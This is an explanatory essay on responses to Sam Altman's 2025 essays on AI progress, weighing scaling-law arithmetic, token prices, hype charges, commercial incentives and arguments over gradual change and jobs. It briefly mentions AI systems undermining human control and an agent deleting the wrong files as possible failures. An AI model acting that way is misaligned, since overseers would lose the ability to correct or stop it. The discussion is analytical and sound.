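# Responses to Sam Altman's "Three Observations" and "The Gentle Singularity"

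## What the two essays claimed

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted two short essays on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) on his personal blog in 2025: *Three Observations* on 9 February and *The Gentle Singularity* on 10 June. In both, he forecast that AI would transform the economy and science within about a decade. He also expected most people's lives to remain recognisable during that change.

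Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and has run it since 2019, apart from a few days in 2023 after its board dismissed him. The company sells the chatbot ChatGPT to consumers and businesses, and access to the models behind it to software developers. On 9 June 2025, the day before the second essay, OpenAI announced $10 billion in annual recurring revenue (current income projected over a year), almost double the $5.5 billion of the year before, according to Fortune (2025). The blogger Simon Willison quoted the company's count of 500 million users in *OpenAI hits $10 billion in annual recurring revenue fueled by ChatGPT growth* (2025). By the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI was taking in $10 billion a quarter and raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

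### The vocabulary

Altman's terms are loosely defined, and some of the later dispute is about what they mean. He called artificial general intelligence (AGI) "a weakly defined term" and used it to mean a system that can handle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. Other definitions are more demanding. In 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". Fortune (2025), in a March article on OpenAI's safety policy, defined AGI as AI that matches or beats a person at all cognitive tasks. Altman said in a footnote that his wording did not change the definitions in OpenAI's agreement with its partner Microsoft. Superintelligence, the next stage, is AI well beyond human ability in most kinds of intellectual work. The takeoff is the period in which AI moves from about human level to far beyond it.

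The singularity is the point at which AI-driven change outruns people's ability to predict or follow it. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge coined the word in this sense, and his *Technological Singularity* (1993) attributed the coming change to machines of greater-than-human intelligence. The futurist Ray Kurzweil helped popularise it with a 2005 book, in which he expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merging of people with computers around 2045 (Fortune, 2026).

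Writers disagree about whether a singularity has to be sudden, partly because the word covers several ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, separated three of them in an essay of 2007:

- Accelerating change: technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming.
- The event horizon: once minds smarter than ours exist, the future becomes far stranger than anything people have imagined, and on the strong version nobody can predict it at all.
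- The intelligence explosion: minds that can improve on human intelligence will design still better minds, in a loop that feeds itself.

Yudkowsky (2007) thought these ideas support one another in their moderate forms but conflict in their strong forms. A forecaster who draws a smooth curve to the end of the century cannot also hold that superhuman minds are unpredictable, or that progress will jump to the speed of transistors once such minds exist. Altman used all three ideas. His opening sentence contains the phrase "event horizon", the self-improving loop comes in the middle, and near the end he describes the smooth exponential curve that makes his singularity gentle.

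### "Three Observations"

The February essay is mostly about economics. Altman made three claims:

1. The intelligence of a model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it. These are chiefly data and computing power, both for training the model and for answering users afterwards.
2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and lower prices lead to much more use.
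3. The social and economic value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential", so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

For the first claim, Altman pointed to scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's prediction error and its size, training data and training computing power. He extended them from prediction error to "intelligence", for which he gave no unit. In a logarithmic relationship, multiplying resources by a fixed amount adds a fixed amount of intelligence. If ten units of resources yield one step of intelligence, a hundred yield two and a thousand yield three. Progress is then predictable, but each step takes ten times the resources of the last. On its own, that would be a reason to stop spending fairly soon.

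The second claim softens this, because whatever level a company reaches soon becomes cheap to sell. Altman's example was the price per token (a word or piece of a word), which he said fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, much faster than tenfold a year. He compared the trend with Moore's law for computer chips, which he described as a doubling every 18 months. Over three years, that rate gives a factor of four, while a tenfold annual fall gives a factor of a thousand.

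The conclusion about investment depends on the third claim. Let intelligence *I* be the base-ten logarithm of resources *R*, so that *R* = 10^*I*. If value grew only exponentially with intelligence, as 10^(*kI*) for some constant *k*, it would equal *R*^*k*, and with *k* below one, each extra dollar would bring in less than the one before. "Super-exponential" growth eventually outpaces every such formula, whatever the value of *k*, so the returns to spending rise once spending is high enough. In an invented example where value is 10^(*I*²), intelligence levels of 1, 2 and 3 require 10, 100 and 1,000 units of resources and are worth 10, 10,000 and a billion. Altman gave no formula for value and no measurements of it to compare with the price figures.

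Altman asked readers to imagine an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks rather than only answering questions, working as a software engineer. It could do most of the work of an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. It would need plenty of supervision, would not come up with the biggest new ideas, and would be surprisingly bad at some things. He then asked them to imagine a million such agents, in every field of knowledge work.

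Altman thought AI might turn out like the transistor, a discovery that spread into nearly every product and benefited almost everyone. He expected people to spend their time in 2025 much as they had in 2024. He also expected some industries to change very little and science to go much faster. Many goods would become far cheaper, while land and luxury goods might become even more expensive. He wrote that by 2035 anyone should be able to use intellectual capacity equal to that of everyone alive in 2025.

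### "The Gentle Singularity"

Four months later, Altman made a bolder claim about AI's progress. The June essay begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He wrote that researchers already had the hardest scientific insights, the ones behind OpenAI's models GPT-4 and o3, and that these would take the field very far. He then had to explain why the world still looked normal.

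His answer was that people get used to each advance. They marvel that AI can write a beautiful paragraph and soon wonder when it will write a novel, or marvel at a diagnosis and then ask about the cure. He wrote that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the least that anyone expects.

Altman's forecast depended on AI speeding up AI research. He reported that scientists were already saying AI made them two or three times more productive, a figure that at least one economist immediately questioned. AI researchers are scientists too, so AI could help them build better AI faster. In full recursive self-improvement, AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI still. Altman granted that a system rewriting its own code with no human involved would be different from what existed, which he called a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. If AI let researchers do a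 decade's work in a year, or in a month, he argued, the pace of progress would clearly change.

He also described other loops. Revenue from AI pays for data centres, which run stronger AI, which earns more revenue. Robots might one day mine, drive trucks and run factories, and so build more robots, chip plants and data centres. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides such loops into software, chip technology and chip production. Software would probably come first, because training a new model takes less time than any other step, and chip production last, because it requires building factories. Altman's larval self-improvement loop belongs mainly to software and his robots to production, so they need not arrive together. He expected the cost of intelligence to fall eventually to near the cost of electricity. By his figures, an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours,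 which an oven uses in a little over a second.

Altman argued that the change would be gentle because exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". He is right about the shape of the curve. If a quantity doubles every year, then in any given year it is about a thousand times its level a decade earlier and will grow about a thousandfold over the next decade. Because this is true of every year, no single year stands out as the break. Altman invited readers to recall how a prediction of near-AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020, and how the five years in between had actually felt.

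In the other half of his reply, Altman wrote that people can adapt to almost anything, and that after the industrial revolution they found new work and new things to want. He thought a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would consider many modern jobs fake. He also saw a lasting advantage over AI in the fact that people are built to care about other people and not much about machines.

He attached dates to some of this, with varying confidence:

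| Date | Forecast | How firmly Altman put it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Agents that do real cognitive work, above all writing code | Already here |
| 2026 | Systems that can work out novel insights | "Will likely" arrive |
| 2027 | Robots that do tasks in the real world | "May" arrive |
| 2030 | One person gets far more done than in 2020 | Stated flatly |
| 2030s | Intelligence and energy become "wildly abundant" | Stated flatly |

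OpenAI's later statement, *AI progress and recommendations*, made a more modest forecast for science, with "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028.

### The two-step plan

Near the end of the June essay, Altman turned to what he called serious challenges and suggested that the best path might have two steps.

The first is to solve the alignment problem, which means getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to pursue. Altman set the standard high by asking for a robust guarantee that AI systems learn and act towards what people collectively want over the long term. His example of failure was the social media feed, whose algorithm predicts what will keep a user scrolling and so serves a short-term preference at the expense of a long-term one.

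The second step is to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any one person, company or country control too much of it. Users should have a lot of freedom within broad bounds that society sets. Altman wanted the conversation about those bounds to start soon, but he did not propose any. He also gave no method for the first step, an omission critics would emphasize.

### What Altman conceded

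The essays included bad news, though some critics write as if they didn't. In June Altman wrote that whole classes of jobs would go away. He warned that a small misalignment, multiplied across hundreds of millions of users, could do a great deal of harm. Even with his plan in place, he expected that "some things will go really wrong". He hoped that abundant intelligence and energy could give people anything else, but added good governance in brackets as a condition.

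The February essay covers politics in more detail. Altman thought the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" and that this might require early intervention. He doubted that technology by itself would make people more equal. As a possible remedy, he suggested giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", an allowance of AI use. He expected some safety decisions to be unpopular. He also feared that authoritarian governments would use AI for mass surveillance, and gave this as a reason to lean towards putting the technology in individuals' hands, even if this made it somewhat less safe.

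Neither essay discusses loss of control, the danger that people could no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. Yet *How we think about safety and alignment*, which Altman's company, OpenAI, published three months before the June essay, lists AI that undermines human control among the possible failures.

### Why release products early

In February Altman argued for launching products "early and often" because this gives society and the technology time to co-evolve. OpenAI made the fullest case for this in the 2023 document, arguing that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one. If people meet increasingly strong systems over time, they can see the benefits and harms for themselves, the economy can adjust, and governments can write rules while the stakes are still fairly low. OpenAI added that developers also learn from real use, and that planning without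 this experience would be very hard because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong.

*Planning for AGI and beyond* also said that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early start to AGI and a slow takeoff. An early start would leave less of a "compute overhang", meaning idle computing power that a new method could suddenly use. A slow takeoff would leave more time to solve the safety problem by experiment.

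By March 2025 this had become a general doctrine. OpenAI said it used to picture AGI as a single moment of transformation, and so had initially withheld GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On that view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so releasing products helps safety.

OpenAI qualified this policy in 2023, promising to change its plans significantly if the dangers of release came to outweigh the benefits. It also expected that even a transition that began slowly would probably move "pretty quickly in the final stages", once AI could speed up its own development. That expectation fits poorly with "The Gentle Singularity", which described progress in June 2025 as a single smooth curve.

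### Four kinds of response

Within hours of the June essay, the AI researcher Gary Marcus accused Altman of hype, and Joe Wilkins described their exchange in *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic*. Other commentators focused on Altman's commercial motive, and The Decoder's *"Unlimited genius" for all* called the February essay a "soothing pill for investors". Safety advocates, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that the word "gentle" hid the main dangers. Gradualists, who expect AI to change society over years or decades, slowly enough for people and institutions to adapt, found Altman's picture broadly realistic. The economic commentator James Pethokoukis expressed some sympathy with it in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* but doubted the timeline.

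## The charge of hype and the seller's motive, February to June 2025

Critics of the two essays complained that Altman's claims went beyond his evidence. A separate complaint was that he had a financial reason to make them. "Three Observations" is the best place to start assessing the evidence, because it contains numbers that anyone can check.

### The arithmetic

If intelligence is the base-ten logarithm of resources, each step up takes ten times the resources of the last. Falling prices offset this. If the cost of a given level of AI drops tenfold every year, a company with a constant budget can buy ten times as much each year and so still climb one step. This assumes that training gets cheaper at the same rate as using AI, though Altman described only the price of use. If costs fell at the pace of Moore's law, roughly 1.6 times a year, the same company would wait about five years for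 each step.

Altman's own example of falling prices does not fit OpenAI's price list. He wrote that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. These were the launch prices, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Launch | Input | Output | Fall since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 | $60 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 | $15 | 6-fold and 4-fold |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | $0.15 | $0.60 | 200-fold and 100-fold |

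*GPT 4.5*, a page on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, lists the same prices for GPT-4o, $5 and $15. GPT-4 would have had to cost $750 for the price to fall 150-fold to $5. Altman probably had GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, in mind, because 150 is the midpoint of its two price falls.

Altman's general rate of tenfold a year still holds despite the mistake, because it lies between the rates implied by two sets of prices. The GPT-4o prices imply a fall of three to five times a year, which understates the fall for a fixed level of ability because GPT-4o was also a better model than GPT-4. The GPT-4o mini prices imply a fall of thirty to fifty times a year, if the small model was as good as the original GPT-4.

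The case for exponentially growing investment rests on the value claim, because the log and price claims give no reason to spend more each year. If anything they favour waiting, since the same step will cost a tenth as much next year, for rivals too. Altman stated the value claim in one sentence of *Three Observations*, without evidence. The thought experiment about a million software agents suggests why the value might be large, but not how fast it grows with intelligence.

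The philosopher Toby Ord had set out the underlying problem four weeks earlier, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). Ord started from the scaling laws that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, in which a model's prediction error falls in proportion to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is training compute. Ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%. Halving the error takes about a million (2^20) times the compute.

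This is a power law. It becomes Altman's logarithmic version only if one measures intelligence by the negative logarithm of the error, because then −log *L* equals 0.05 log *C* plus a constant. Ord instead used 1/*L*, which he called accuracy, and found that compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy. Both describe the same data, so the claim that intelligence is the log of resources depends partly on the choice of unit.

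The returns diminish severely on either measure. Ord noted that each GPT generation from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as the one before, and that computer scientists usually regard a method as brute force if it needs exponentially more resources for linear gains. He called the scaling laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

Ord also made a better case for Altman's value claim than Altman did, though he offered it as a possibility, while Altman listed it among his observations. Ord suggested that financial returns might rise much faster than technical measures of quality, and that a system able to replace more than half of human labour would repay enormous costs. If returns grew faster than spending, we would expect a few companies to each invest as much as they could, which is roughly what the industry looks like.

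### Marcus and the Orion model

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of OpenAI's methods, published two attacks on scaling in the ten days after the February essay. He did not cite the essay in either, though both bear on its claim that spending produces "continuous and predictable gains".

On 13 February, Marcus (2025) responded in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall* to Altman's announcement that a model known internally as Orion would be released as GPT-4.5. Many people had expected OpenAI's next large model to be GPT-5, and the Wall Street Journal had reported in December that the project was late and very expensive. Marcus inferred that Orion had fallen short of what the scaling laws implied, and that OpenAI withheld the name GPT-5 because nobody would have taken the model seriously as AGI. He also inferred that the company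 was giving up on "pure scaling", meaning more data and bigger models, and turning to other methods such as giving models more computing time for each answer.

Six days later, Marcus's *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) gave the general argument, much of it from his 2022 article. He argued that scaling laws, like Moore's law, are "mere observations that might not hold forever". He also argued that they track the wrong thing, because getting better at predicting the next word is not the same as understanding. His example was Grok 3, which still made basic errors in maths and spelling even though Elon Musk said it had 15 times the compute of Grok 2. He thought extra computing time per answer would help for a while, but mostly in maths and coding, where developers can generate large amounts of verified training data.

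GPT-4.5 came out at the end of February, and Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* gives some of the launch results. The model gave false answers 37% of the time on a test of factual questions, against 62% for GPT-4o. It scored 45% on a coding benchmark, about double GPT-4o's 23% but well below the 60% of o3-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering. It cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o for input and 10 times as much for output. OpenAI's announcement described two routes to better AI: reasoning and unsupervised learning, which GPT-4.5 scaled up.

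This is weaker evidence against the log claim than Marcus supposed. A logarithmic law implies that a much more expensive model will be only modestly better, as GPT-4.5 was. Altman had also counted the computing power used to run a model among his "resources", so his formula covered the move to reasoning. GPT-4.5 does weaken Altman's claim about value, because the extra step of intelligence came at ten times the price or more, and OpenAI was openly unsure whether to keep selling the model.

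Marcus claimed that scale alone would not produce AGI, and many researchers agreed. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reported a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which over three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Marcus also claimed that AGI was "increasingly unlikely" in the near term and that many AI companies would probably never make back their investments. This broader claim does not follow from the first, because companies can combine scale with other methods, as OpenAI was already doing.

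### The loss record of November 2026

Better evidence came 21 months later. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the prediction error of the company's base models, which have learned to predict text but had no further training, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI measured this error on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not trained on.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explained the measure with an example. A model is given "I really like", and its score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true next word, "chocolate". The scores are averaged over every token in the sample, and a lower average is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. The typical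 (geometric mean) probability a model gave to the correct next token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to the data. The error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times faster. Under a power law with steadily growing compute, the error should fall by the same percentage every year, so the absolute drop should shrink slightly each year instead of growing sevenfold.

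The lack of progress in base models supports Marcus's criticism fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that OpenAI's base models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except for GPT-4.5, which was bigger. The company's progress in that period therefore came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, dated an acceleration in capabilities to the months when developers began training models to reason and giving them more computing time per answer.

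The steep stretch is evidence against a wall. If pure scaling had stopped working for good in early 2025, base models should not have begun improving faster than ever a year later. The LessWrong user gw offered a mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026), arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and that when it fixed the problem, the gains from two years of ordinary research and unused computing power arrived together. If so, the flat years were a poor test of scaling, because OpenAI had done little of it apart from GPT-4.5.

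None of this settles whether the log claim is true. OpenAI plotted error against dates, not resources, and Raschka wanted to see the same chart with training compute on the x-axis. The measurements have problems too. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and the sample was small. Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact, and Mowshowitz doubted that it was but could not rule it out.

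Progress also depended on more than resources. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the other causes by training small models with each year's public methods and each year's public data, from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. They warned that data quality may matter less for large models.

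Altman's formula therefore needs another term, for how efficiently developers use resources. Intelligence is at best the log of resources plus the log of that efficiency, which can rise suddenly. Altman allowed for this indirectly, since better methods are one reason prices fall. But sudden gains in efficiency make progress less predictable than "spend more, get more" implies, and they support Marcus's view that the field would need new ideas as well as money.

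Prediction error is also an imperfect guide to ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed the equivalent curve for OpenAI's rival Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He called prediction error an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after this first stage of training. But he pointed out that it does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code or solve science problems. As Yudkowsky remarked when the chart came out, nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of error. OpenAI found that a model with a prediction error of about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics. That is hard to reconcile with Marcus's broad claim, but no scaling law had predicted such results at that level of error.

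The value claim remains untested. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at about four times the rate of June 2025. That is very fast growth, but it can't be compared with growth in intelligence, which has no unit of measurement.

### Holmes, users and hype

Within hours of the publication of "The Gentle Singularity" in June, Marcus wrote on X that Altman "keeps doubling down on bigger and bigger promises that are harder to keep", and asked whether Elizabeth Holmes had done the same. He attached a picture of Altman's head on a portrait of Holmes. Holmes founded Theranos, a blood-testing company once valued at $9 billion, which collapsed after investigators found that its leaders had deceived investors about its technology.

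Altman replied that he respected Marcus's "commitment to the bit", and that he couldn't tell whether Marcus was a troll or "just extremely intellectually dishonest". He said OpenAI had hundreds of millions of happy users and the fifth-biggest website in the world, and that people were calling it the biggest change ever to their productivity. "We deliver," he wrote, and "he keeps ordering us off his lawn." Marcus answered, by Wilkins's account, that he would be praising OpenAI if it weren't for the hype, much of it Altman's own. He said the hype had "massively overstated" what the technology could do now and in the near future, and was harming the world.

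Altman had a good answer to the comparison with Holmes. Theranos's machines did not do what the company said, whereas ChatGPT plainly worked well enough for hundreds of millions of people to keep using it. But Marcus had attacked Altman's promises, and a chatbot's popularity in 2025 does not show whether superintelligence will arrive in 2030 or not at all this century. Once Marcus dropped the comparison and accused Altman of exaggeration instead, Altman's list of successes no longer answered the charge.

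### Scientists' wages

The June essay said scientists were telling OpenAI that AI had made them two or three times more productive, a claim about the present that could be checked immediately. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether their wages shouldn't then be two or three times higher too. When someone asked why, he answered, "Supply and demand." In a competitive market, employers bid for workers until pay matches the value of what one more worker adds. If that value had tripled, universities and companies should have been outbidding each other for scientists, but they weren't.

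Zvi Mowshowitz put the question to o3-pro, an OpenAI model, and shared its answer. According to o3-pro, contracts and institutional pay scales hold wages steady, and employers keep part of any gain. Pay also follows the revenue a worker brings in, which can rise much less than technical output. A scientist might get a 10% raise years after becoming more productive.

Most of that is sound economics, and it weakens Hanson's objection, since he was writing when the tools in question were at most a year or two old. A scientist who writes code three times faster also hasn't made three times as many discoveries. But this last point counts against Altman too, because he did not say who the scientists were, how many had told him this, or what they meant by productive. Flat wages don't refute the figure, which was only a report of what some users had said. Altman nevertheless placed it directly before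 his argument that AI would speed up AI research, and that argument depends on real gains in research output.

### The argument from incentives

Several commentators were more interested in why Altman had written the essays than in whether they were true. In *Observations About Sam Altman's Observations*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler thought the February post read rather like an official OpenAI post of talking points, although it was on a personal blog. He also wondered about the timing, just before the Super Bowl in which OpenAI ran its first television advertisement, but thought the advertisement was almost the opposite of the essay. He allowed that Altman might simply be writing to organize his thoughts.

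The text supports the impression that it is a company document. It opens with "Our mission", uses "we" throughout, thanks three reviewers, and ends with a footnote reassuring readers about OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft.

In the June TechCrunch article *Sam Altman thinks AI will have 'novel insights' next year*, Zeff (2025) called "The Gentle Singularity" typical of Altman. Zeff wrote that Altman was "hyping up the promise of AGI" and suggesting that OpenAI was close to it, while playing down its arrival. That combination suits a company with two audiences, since investors want to hear that AGI is near and everyone else wants to hear that their lives will carry on. TechRadar guessed, less flatteringly, that Altman might be trying to explain why AGI had not arrived yet.

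James Pethokoukis made the most detailed argument about the timing of the June essay, which he said looked like a planned answer to growing public anxiety. He called Altman "hardly a disinterested observer". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had just warned of unemployment as high as 20%, and Altman told readers that people had found new work after the industrial revolution. A Pew survey had found that only 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56% of experts, and Altman described superintelligence as arriving gradually and soon feeling routine. Pethokoukis argued that people stop resisting a future that seems inevitable and unthreatening.

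Pethokoukis's reading is plausible, but he was guessing that Altman had the poll in mind. Altman had also taken the same calm tone in February, before the alarm, when he wrote that the world "will not change all at once; it never does".

A motive to say that superintelligence is close can make Altman's word worthless as evidence, but a critic needs evidence about AI to show that he is wrong. In an invented example, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that superintelligence is close, and an expert then says that it is. If the expert is disinterested and would be nine times as likely to say so if it were true as if it were false, the reader should raise the estimate to about 69%. If the expert has a company to fund and would be only one and a half times as likely to say so if it were true, the estimate should rise to about 27%. If the expert would say so in any case, the estimate should stay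 at 20%. However strong the motive to say it, the reader never has reason to go below 20%.

The discount also applies only to claims that readers must take on Altman's word, such as his claim about scientists' productivity or his statement that most of the path ahead "is now lit". Anyone can look up token prices, so the discount doesn't apply to them.

A financial interest also doesn't mean that Altman was insincere. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies had made big investments which "have to pay off". In the same article, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested a simpler reason for the gap between companies and academics: people who are very optimistic about current methods are more likely to work at the companies betting on them. If he is right, the people running AI companies believe what they say, but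 outsiders should still discount it, because the companies attract believers whether or not the belief is correct.

Critics have stakes too. Marcus founded an AI company that Uber bought, has long championed a rival approach to AI, and began predicting trouble for scaling in 2022. Those stakes are not a reason to dismiss his argument about Orion either.

The argument from incentives is weakest as a guide to which way Altman was likely to err, because those who made it disagreed. Marcus thought that commercial pressure led him to exaggerate what AI would soon do. The writer Daniel Faggella, whom Mowshowitz quoted, thought it led him to understate how violent the change would be. Faggella said that the singularity certainly wouldn't be gentle, but that Altman called it gentle because his incentives "make it hard to say otherwise".

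## Whether gradual change would be safe change

Altman expected superintelligence soon, and expected living through its arrival to "feel impressive but manageable". A reader could accept every date in "The Gentle Singularity" and still reject the claim that the change would be gentle. Altman based that claim on the shape of the curve of technological progress and on people's record of adapting. Other writers made a stronger case for gradual change, though few of them were defending him.

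### The case for gradual change

The best argument for the gentle thesis is that important technologies have tended to take a while to raise productivity as they moved from the laboratory to the market. Pethokoukis called himself "baseline sympathetic" to the thesis for this reason.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) developed this argument furthest in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They divide the path from invention to effect into four stages: developers build a model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to fit them. Each stage can only move so fast, and a more capable model does little to speed up the later ones. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. Almost a year after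 ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect slow effects even if AI keeps improving quickly.

The pace of change is uncertain. The blogger Scott Alexander noted in *My AI Opinions* that personal computers took about 20 years to reach most jobs after becoming invaluable for them. AI has so far spread faster than the PC in nearly every way, so he took ten years as a naive middle estimate, and he thought AI might shorten this by helping to organise its own adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust claims of rapid adoption that count everyone who has tried a chatbot. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million. But Alexander cited revenue, which is harder to dismiss because people rarely keep paying for a tool they don't use.

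Altman's own remarks did not always support the historical argument. In December 2025 he told the talk-show host Jimmy Fallon that the world had never adopted any other technology this fast. He worried that people might not have time to adapt, adding that "you could imagine us getting that wrong" (Fortune, 2025).

A second argument is for releasing AI systems early. In his January blog post "Reflections", Altman (2025) called gradual release the best way to make an AI system safe. At its strongest, the argument is that people meet a weak version of each problem before the strong one. They see clumsy AI scams before convincing ones, and a company can fix an agent that deletes the wrong files before it builds one that runs a power station. OpenAI also said it could release later systems more narrowly, for example only to trusted users, or keep an AI private and release technologies the AI had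 developed.

Whether gradual change would be safe depends on whether lessons from one system carry over to the next. OpenAI called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones, and said its hope of using greater intelligence to align superintelligence was "not yet proven".

According to Pethokoukis, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, said that Altman and Amodei were making "very bold, very testable predictions" and that we would soon know whether they were right. To Altman's credit, he gave years for his predictions about robots, which makes them easier to check. But only his claims about technology are testable in this way, because he did not say what would count as an unmanageable singularity.

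Few writers defended the gentle thesis by name. Pethokoukis defended it in one sentence, but the same history made him doubt Altman's timeline, since he saw no sign of rapid change in economic data, business adoption or financial markets. Narayanan and Kapoor named neither essay in their guide and mentioned Altman only in connection with GPT-5. They expect a gentle future partly because they think the superintelligence that Altman was planning to build is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

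*Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring*, by Chris McKay, was the most sympathetic reading of both essays. McKay found Altman's honesty about the challenges refreshing and thought the essay captured how technological revolutions unfold. But he suspected that gentleness might be this revolution's "most dangerous aspect", because a dramatic break can force people to adapt, while a change that is gradual and then sudden can catch them unprepared.

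### Calm, adaptation and work

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote the most detailed reply to the June essay. He thanked Altman for publishing it, then went through it passage by passage.

Mowshowitz started with Altman's observation that the world was still much less weird than one might expect. He called this the calm before the storm, and argued that the world will look strange once a company has built superintelligence, not when it is only close to doing so. This is a good objection, because people who expect a gentle singularity and people who expect a violent one would both have predicted a fairly normal 2025. A normal 2025 therefore can't help anyone choose between the two views.

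He also doubted that people had got used to AI. Even he had not found time to work out everything that OpenAI's o3 could do, and he thought most people picked the easy uses and ignored the rest. On this account, scams, deepfakes and large productivity gains were rare in 2025 because few people had tried to produce them. One of his readers attributed the calm to AI's lack of a body, and expected the real weirdness to begin when, for example, someone calls a plumber and five drones arrive.

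Altman had reassured readers that people in the 2030s would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz pointed out that people did all of those things in 1000 BCE, so Altman was promising little more than that people would be alive. OpenAI had been blunter in March, when it wrote that the world after AGI would probably differ more from today's world than today's world differs from the 1500s.

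Altman claimed that people can adapt to almost anything. Mowshowitz agreed that they can adapt to some changes, but objected that nobody can adapt to decapitation, to losing the resources they need to live, or to competing with something sufficiently more capable than they are. We can't settle this by looking at history, because everyone who writes about past adaptation belongs to a society that survived.

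Altman's precedent for jobs was the industrial revolution, after which people found new work. Mowshowitz replied that earlier machines were tools, which left people as the most capable agents and gave them more to do. Altman was describing systems that would be better than people at both the old jobs and the new ones. Mowshowitz granted an exception for work that "doesn't count unless a human does it".

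Economists' standard answer is that people can earn a living even alongside something better at everything, as long as its time is scarce. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still hires the secretary. But Altman forecast that intelligence would stop being scarce and that its cost would approach the cost of electricity. Suppose a task takes a person an hour and an AI system a thousand queries. At Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours per query, the AI uses about a third of a kilowatt-hour, or roughly five cents' worth of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the price of AI fell to that level, nobody could charge much more than five cents for the hour. Altman's forecast of abundance therefore undermines his forecast about jobs, except where customers specifically want a person. The jobs forecast then depends mostly on his claim that people are built to care about other people.

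Mowshowitz used chess to illustrate where the partnership between people and machines leads. Computers began by losing to people and then overtook them. For a brief period a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but eventually the person added nothing. He thought medical diagnosis was going the same way, and that doctors were arguably already making results worse when they overruled the AI. He was also unimpressed by Altman's prediction that people and machines would slowly merge, because chess players who want a real game have to play without a computer's help.

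Chess may be a poor guide to other work. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are relatively few real tasks where human limits matter as much as they do in chess, which rewards sheer calculation. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, the partnership could last much longer in those fields. But Mowshowitz's argument requires only that enough tasks resemble chess that most people can no longer earn a living from the rest.

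### A plan without a method

Altman's two-step plan was to solve alignment and then spread superintelligence widely. Mowshowitz complained that, for the first step, Altman named the problem without proposing any way to solve it. One of Mowshowitz's readers added that nothing in the essay suggested the problem might be hard.

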